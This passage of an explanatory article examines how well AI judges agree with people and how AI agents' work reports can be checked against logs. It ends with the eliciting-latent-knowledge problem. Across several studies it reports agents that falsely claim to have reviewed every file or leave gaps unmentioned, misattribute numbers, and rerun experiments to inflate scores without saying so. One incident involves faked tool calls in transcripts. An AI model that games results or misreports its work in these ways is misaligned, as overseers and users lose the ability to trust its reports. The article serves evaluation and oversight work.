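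The guarantee covers average agreement with people over all accepted verdicts, so it does not mean that each verdict has a 90% chance of agreeing with them, or that the verdicts are correct. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues relaxed that assumption by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but the change was mild because all the questions came from the same website. A company screening for rare violations would also need a separate target for flags, because a program could meet an overall target by clearing every case.

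### Prediction sets and preference cycles

Conformal prediction replaces a single score with a set of plausible human scores. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied it to four judges that rated article summaries from 1 to 5. The method measures the gaps between a judge's scores and human scores on labelled cases, then finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of those gaps. If the margin is 1 point, a new score of 4 becomes the set {3, 4, 5}. As long as the new cases resemble the labelled ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the human score.

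On average, the sets contained about 3 of the 5 possible scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for both fluency and factual consistency. A set containing nearly every score is a clear sign that the judge's rating means little.

Gupta and Kumar go further and recommend using the width of the set to decide which individual cases need human review. The evidence for this is weak. Across all judges and criteria, the correlation between a set's width and the judge's error was 0.58, but within single criteria it ranged from −0.01 to 0.34. Low correlations within a criterion are to be expected, because the method uses the same margin for every summary that one judge rates on one criterion, so the width varies only because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 produces a set of five scores and a score of 5 produces a set of three, however hard either summary was to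 rate. The widths can therefore help identify a judge that is bad at rating fluency, but they are of little use for finding which of its fluency ratings are wrong. A margin that widened as the judge's confidence fell would be more informative, but Gupta and Kumar leave that for later work.

Preference cycles are a warning sign that can be detected without human labels. A judge produces a cycle if it prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the summaries have a true order, at least one of these verdicts is wrong, but a cycle may also mean that the three are about equally good.

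Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, and 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is much higher because each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 groups of three. For Llama 3.1 70B on coherence, 0.8% of groups formed a cycle and 33% of documents had at least one. If cycles occurred independently at that rate, about 36% of documents would have at least one, so this result does not suggest that particular documents were especially prone to cycles.

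Mistral Small's cycles, by contrast, were concentrated in fewer documents. If cycles occurred independently at its rate of 4.1%, about 90% of documents would contain at least one, but only 50% did. The worst document had 17, while a judge that chose at random would average 14. Counting the cycles in each case is therefore more useful than checking whether there are any. An absence of cycles is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since a judge that always preferred the longer summary would never produce one.

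### Why a majority vote may add nothing

Another common way to check a verdict is to ask several judges and take the majority answer. Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. But if they make identical errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so the two extra judges add no accuracy. The vote is also unanimous on every case, so the level of agreement can't help the team tell wrong verdicts from right ones.

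Real panels fall between these extremes. A standard formula converts n judges into an effective number of independent ones, using the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

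The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli takes this as evidence that panels cannot replace independent evaluation. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have labels. The average judge on the main dataset was right on only 67.5%, so the panel was a decent hedge against picking a bad one. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the 100 people were divided.

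### How much judges' errors overlap

Better judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
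| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The third panel had judges from three different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time instead of 93%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority was right on 68%, below the judges' average of 71%.

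Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Error correlations between leading models averaged 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between leading and small models was only 0.07, so adding the small ones greatly increased the effective number of judges. Hossain and colleagues state in their introduction that this mixture also gave the highest majority-vote accuracy. That holds for the safety dataset, but on RewardBench the three leading models did better without the small ones, whose votes were more independent but often wrong.

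Other studies have found the same overlap when models answer questions themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement due to high accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one without the answers.

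Overlap also distorts significance tests. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not independent evidence, so the test should count each pair once. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples of 100 pairs. In up to 28% of them, a test that counted every vote separately found one system significantly better, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

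A team can use a labelled sample to measure how often its judges make the same errors. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, independent errors would coincide on 1% of cases. If both are wrong on 6%, the correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.56, and their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Disagreements are still useful because at least one judge must be wrong, so it makes sense to send those cases to people first. People also need to read a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because that is where the shared errors are.

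### Fourteen judges that approved nearly everything

A panel is least helpful when its members are all biased in the same direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

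Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, which no voting rule could have caught. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may well catch more.

A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a minority veto, in which the panel rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. This is the opposite of MagicSchool's rule that every repeated run must agree before a judge raises a flag. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It was also more robust than majority voting to the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unreadable.

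The veto was much better at estimating what share of a model's feedback was valid. Its largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting after the researchers had repaired most of the missing verdicts, and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The veto's estimates are close mostly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 are invalid. The veto rejects 23 of those and another 42 that are valid, for a total of 65, close to the true 75. But nearly two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes, and it misses 52 of the invalid pieces. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, so another task would need its own labels.

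Their second remedy is a regression that jointly estimates each judge's error rates and each model's share of valid feedback. It applies the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to every pairing of a judge with a model, which gives 196 equations and 42 unknowns. Human labels for some of the models keep the estimates from simply reproducing the judges' leniency. The largest error was 15.8 points without any labelled models, and using five reduced it to 1.2 points on the remaining labelled model. Labelling those five took about 200 hours.

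The regression assumes that a judge is equally good at assessing every model's feedback, which seems to have been close enough to true here. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows that this assumption can fail badly elsewhere. The regression also doesn't correct individual verdicts, so students would still have any bad feedback that the judges approved.

### When judges favour their own output

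Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or that of related models, more than the quality of the output deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

Shared errors can produce a similar effect without the judge recognising its own work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and for every judge this held after controlling for the models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A likely reason is that a judge without a key has to rely on the answer it would have given, so it marks that answer correct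 even when it is wrong. Keeping a judge's own model off a leaderboard does not solve this, because similar models still benefit.

Where answers are objectively right or wrong, a team can use reference labels to separate a judge's bias towards its own model from differences in answer quality. The team looks only at wrong answers and measures what share of each model's the judge passed. If the judge passed 30% of its own model's wrong answers and 15% of a rival's, it favoured its own model, whichever model was better overall. The labellers should not know which model wrote which answer.

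In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure self-preference on open-ended answers without human labels. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and one rated equally good from another model. It made each choice twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and they counted self-preference only if it picked its own answer both times.

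To get a baseline, each model also judged equally good pairs that two other models had written. The researchers chose one answer in each pair in advance and counted how often the model picked it in both orders. Their measure of bias is the difference between the two rates:

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
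| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Better models were not reliably fairer. A neutral result can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no measured bias, but it picked its own answer in both answer orders only 0.7% of the time and did no better than chance when one answer was clearly superior. It seems to have chosen mostly by position. Yang and colleagues therefore test whether a model can recognise a clearly better answer before interpreting its bias, and seven of the 20 failed that test.

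Subtracting the baseline achieves less than Yang and colleagues believe. It removes the effect of verdicts that flip with the order, but not the effect of a general preference for some style. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will pick its own more often, but the baseline, which comes from its choices between other models' answers, will not rise comparably. A positive result could therefore mean that the judge recognises its own writing, or only that it likes the way it writes. Either would distort a leaderboard, but the remedies differ. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also measures self-preference against outside judges, and found that response style influences it.

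The other weak point is that the method relies on two AI judges to define equal quality, and they may share blind spots. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. On 1,000 answers that Yang and colleagues selected to be hard to tell apart, the method and three human experts agreed on whether two answers were equally good 79.8% of the time. A team with a limited labelling budget could spend it on such pairs, since a small error in measuring their quality can look like bias.

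Changing the judge's instructions reduced self-preference in the four models the researchers tried it on. The judge had to choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately, and the majority of those five choices decided the verdict. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 70% in LongCat and by an average of less than 20% in the other three. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

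## Checking an agent's report against the record of its work

The checks described so far compare an AI judge with people or with other judges. An agent's report on its own work can be checked against firmer evidence, the work record. This is the log of the agent's tool calls, outputs and files, kept independently of what the agent says. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, somebody can look up the test run. Studies published between September and November 2026 compared coding and research agents' reports with their work records and found that the two often did not match.

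### Going through a report claim by claim

The reviewer first splits the report into claims they can check against the record. "I fixed the login bug, and all 40 tests pass" contains at least three: the agent changed the login code, the change fixed the bug, and 40 tests ran and passed. If the agent adds that the code is now more elegant, the reviewer can ignore that claim.

Next, the reviewer looks for the log entry, file or test result that bears on each claim. This evidence has to concern the same object, conditions and version as the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University and Microsoft, describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The record contained a successful health check, but it was for an older version of the software, and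 the new version had not started yet.

An agent's report is not evidence for its own claims, and neither is anything copied from it. Checking software can easily treat such copies as evidence by mistake. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks whether the numbers in AI-written research papers appear in the agents' result files. During development, they noticed that it was also searching rendered copies of the papers, which would contain every number.

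The reviewer then gives each claim one of four labels:

- **Supported:** the record establishes the claim as worded.
- **Contradicted:** the record shows that the claim is false.
- **Beyond the evidence:** the record establishes something narrower than the claim, for example that one component works when the agent reported that the whole program does.
- **Undecidable:** the part of the record that would settle the claim is missing.

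Yang and colleagues call a claim "unfaithful" if the evidence contradicts it or if it goes beyond the evidence, and they leave a claim unresolved if the evidence can't settle it. They don't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent never tested it. For example, they accepted an agent's claim that a standard installation command had created a certain file, because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

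### A worked example: repairing a database

In one case, a user complained that a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread the code and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

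The first two claims below come from that report. The third is invented, to show the remaining label.

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added calls to the routine | The edited files | Supported |
| The tables will exist when the program needs them | The routine's code, and the same errors after the restart | Contradicted |
| The tables disappeared after last month's update | No logs from last month | Undecidable |

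A reviewer who had seen only the edited files would have had to label the second claim "beyond the evidence", since adding a call to a routine doesn't show that the routine works. The restart shows whether the claim was true only if nobody changed the code between the report and the restart. Otherwise the errors might come from a newer version.

The agent did make the edit, and an accurate report would still have included it. The agent could have written that it had added the calls but had not yet restarted the server to see whether the tables appeared.

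### OverclaimBench

An overclaim is a statement that work was done which the agent's own work record contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim about something easy to verify, namely whether they had read the files they were asked to review. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

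- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

Each agent was instructed to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line software, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every task fit within each proprietary model's context window, so those agents had room to read everything.

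Software measured what an agent had read, without an AI judge. For each file, it listed the lines that appeared in no other file, and it counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Files read by subagents (helper agents that do part of the main agent's work) also counted, but files whose names were only listed did not. This standard is lenient, because one line of a long file is enough.

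Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of touched and untouched files. It found that 152 reports disclosed the gap, 213 didn't mention it and 409 falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading.

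| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Falsely claimed full review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Each model named in the table had 100 runs. Grok made the fewest explicit false claims, so a test that counted only false statements would have ranked it first. But 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading because it usually didn't mention that they were incomplete.

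Some of the overclaims were very large, as when Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening one. Others were misleading but literally true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. The judge classed that report as an omission.

The lenient standard also missed some exaggerated reports. Among the runs that accessed every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of their text, and this counted as a complete review.

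The evidence that the judge classified the reports correctly is weaker. Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each of the 774 reports eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, which does not affect the 80.4%. But repeating the classification tests only the judge's reliability, and they report no comparison with human labels. The task was fairly easy, since the judge was told which files the agent had missed. The 17 example runs in the paper are persuasive, but they were chosen for clarity, and for three combinations of task and verdict Smyth and colleagues found no run whose label a reader would accept immediately. Having two people label 200 of the reports blind would have resolved most of these doubts.

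The rates also come from demanding tasks. Simpler collections of files did not reliably make agents overclaim, so the researchers built larger ones with nested folders and evidence spread over several files. They tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### What the false claims concealed

Each OverclaimBench task contained one to four planted faults, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%, and agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

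Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the largest share of faults, 76.8%. Many of those admissions came from the proofs task, whose faults were particularly hard to find. The other groups had different mixes of tasks too, so the gap between 58.2% and 32.4% is not a clean measure of the effect of overclaiming. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this gap as a 1.8-fold difference in the chance of missing at least one fault, but the percentages are shares of individual faults missed.

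Whether the agent had read the relevant lines mattered far more. Agents reported 83.2% of the faults for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. The user therefore knows where to look for missed faults if the agent admits that it left 22 files unread, but has no reason to look if the agent falsely claims a full review.

### What delegation changed

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half. Subagents helped with the work itself:

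| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes from the last row that subagents do not improve honesty. That is a fair conclusion about incomplete reviews, but someone who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete. Multiplying the last two rows gives about 276 misleading reports without subagents (46% of all reports) and 183 with them (about 31%). Sonnet 5 was the only model whose misleading reports increased, from 45 to 48.

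The two columns also contain different kinds of incomplete review. With subagents, the gaps were probably smaller on average, and the main agent had not done all the reading itself. It may have claimed a complete review because its subagents said they had read everything. The experiment did not test this explanation, but anyone checking a delegated report needs the subagents' logs as well as their summaries.

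### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

OverclaimBench examines one kind of claim on tasks built to be tedious. Yang and colleagues looked at ordinary work, using SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims and found eleven kinds, in four groups:

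| Group | Share of claims | Kinds | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished work reported as complete; behaviour promised under conditions the code does not handle; an intermediate result taken as proof of the final one | After 225 tests passed, an agent reported "Done", but it had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities; wrong account of actions; wrong check results | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
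| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes; incorrect technical rules | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version | An agent said that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

A few claims belong to more than one group. Two researchers classified the claims separately, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.757 across the eleven kinds. The shares cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice.

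Most of these reports described real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the agent did send its change somewhere. A reviewer who checks only that tests ran and files changed would therefore accept many of the unfaithful reports.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The median time was 5.57 minutes; a few long disputes raised the average. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool use but not the gaps before the user's next message, so nobody knows how much of their own time users lost.

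The researchers estimated how common the problem is from a separate sample of 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a report as having no unfaithful claims if its only doubtful claims were undecidable, so the true share in this sample may be higher.

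### An automatic detector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report, compare each with the record, and return a verdict with the evidence for it. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same files and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

| | Precision on unfaithful claims | Share of unfaithful claims found | Macro-F1 |
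|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 93.06% |
| One-question baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 97.21% on faithful claims, which are much more common, and 88.91% on unfaithful ones. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of those and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised nearly 80.

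The improvement is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. FaithDetector received guidance based on the eleven kinds of unfaithful claim, and it also had to work through the report claim by claim. Working claim by claim may have produced most of the improvement, in which case a team could get much of the benefit without the classification.

The scores also cover only claims that the researchers had identified and could label. If an unfaithful claim was not on their list, failing to detect it did not lower the detector's score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors. FaithDetector is itself an AI judge, so a company would have to validate it on the company's own code before using it.

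### Why the two rates cannot be compared

The 80.4% from OverclaimBench and the 37.24% from SWE-chat have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that agents behave twice as badly in tests as in real work. The OverclaimBench figure is the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews only. Among all 1,140 runs, the share is 54.6%.

That figure is no more comparable, because OverclaimBench counts reports that don't mention unread files, while Yang and colleagues count only claims that an agent actually made. If silence is excluded, 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs contained a false claim of full review. The closeness to 37.24% is a coincidence. OverclaimBench checks one claim per report and would miss a wrong test result, whereas Yang and colleagues check every claim they can identify, so longer reports give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Smyth and colleagues also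 designed the OverclaimBench tasks to strain an agent's thoroughness, while the SWE-chat sessions come from early adopters who chose to share their logs.

Neither figure is an estimate for agents in general. A team that wants to know how often its own agents' reports are wrong has to check a sample of them.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

When an AI research agent reports a number that its experiments do not support, it may have made the number up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this possibility on papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

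The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they excluded numbers that were not results, 211 remained, of which 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 did not appear there at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

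The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the number, and it fails here because a misattributed number is in the files. In the two samples, that check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also asks whether the words around the number in the paper match the words attached to it in the result file:

score = shared words ÷ √(words around the claim × distinct words in both places together)

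Suppose the sentence in the paper has 9 relevant words, the file entry has 4, and they share 3. Together they have 10 distinct words, and the score is 3 ÷ √90, or about 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten nearby numbers, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the original number only if it outscores all ten. This guards against a match that any nearby number could have produced.

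The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were correctly attributed. But so were 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify, so a failure to certify a number is only a reason for a person to look at it. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the correctly attributed numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correctly attributed. It therefore makes sense to use both and have people review any number that either one does not accept.

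The human labels seem good, but the paper's kappa of 0.89 between the two labellers, on 48 numbers, was calculated after the first labeller revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. Before the revision, it was 0.75.

The checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and between 8% and 17% from each of the other seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker found about half of the supported numbers in the labelled sample whichever agent had written them. But they had deliberately drawn about 40% of that sample from certified numbers, which by itself would make that share look similar across agents. Some of the gap may come from how clearly each agent names the entries in its result files.

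### Reports that mislead without a false statement

A report can give the reader the wrong impression even after every claim in it has been checked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, after adjustment for training time, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

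Both agents' write-ups made their work seem more impressive than it was. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited when random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work those methods were based on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

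A reviewer who starts from the report will find little to object to in a case like this. The reviewer also has to start from the record, list the events that would change a reader's opinion (failed tests, discarded results, repeated runs), and check whether the report mentions them. OverclaimBench catches omissions by doing this for unread files. For a research project, deciding which events matter takes someone who knows the field, and reading the record can take long enough to cancel much of the benefit of using an agent.

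### What developers disclose

AI developers have started to track this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

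A buyer can learn from these disclosures what to look for, but a developer's own remedy may not work on the buyer's tasks. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues found that 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, were still misleading. The training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to these reviews, because reading several hundred files is tedious but possible.

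### When the record is not enough

These checks require a complete record. In OverclaimBench, the software stored subagents' activity separately, and the researchers had to gather it before measuring anything. Without it, an agent whose subagents had read every file would have seemed to be lying when it said the files had been read. The six numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not find may likewise have been computed but never saved.

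An agent can also leave information out of the record during ordinary work. In one SWE-chat session, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and filtered the output down to a summary line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It then reported "All clean". That summary line can appear even when the tool has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. Keeping the tool's unfiltered output where the agent cannot edit it would have let a reviewer check the claim directly.

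Deliberate tampering is rarer but has happened. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A record that the agent can write to is therefore not an independent check on the agent's report.

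Even a perfect record of an agent's work doesn't show what the agent believed when it wrote its report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" when the log contains a failure. The agent may have misread the log or lost the result from its memory. The paper requires evidence of what the agent believed at the time, such as its original reasoning, before calling it dishonest, and otherwise treats the case as inconclusive. A user deciding whether to accept the work can usually ignore this question, because the tests failed either way. It matters more to a developer, because a memory fault and a tendency to deceive need different fixes.

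The record is also poor evidence of how carefully an agent checked something. In the proofs task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs it approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and said that it had checked the argument line by line. The log could show that the whole file had reached the model, but only someone who understood the mathematics could tell that the check had failed.

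An accurate report can describe bad work. One OverclaimBench agent accurately stated which parts of the infrastructure configuration it had read in full and which it had only searched. It had read the file with the disabled fraud alarm but did not report the fault. A company that scores its agents' reports for accuracy therefore has to score the work separately, because an agent could get a full score for accurately reporting that it did very little.

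## Reports that cannot be checked against a record

A work record can show that an agent deleted a file, but not why the agent deleted it, whether it knew that somebody needed the file, or whether it would have done the same if nobody had been watching. For these questions, people often have only the agent's own account.

Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but does not reveal in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem using the example of a diamond in a vault.

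### The diamond in the vault

An AI system operates the vault's equipment. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine.

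The predictor can predict that footage correctly only if it has worked out that someone would tamper with the camera. The developers want access to what it has worked out, so they add a second output that shares the predictor's internal processing and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Christiano and colleagues introduced the term "reporter" for this output. The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

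This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that answer.

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
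| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tampers undetectably | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. Nobody can label the cases in that row correctly from the footage, so they are missing from the training data and from any labelled sample drawn the same way.

### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

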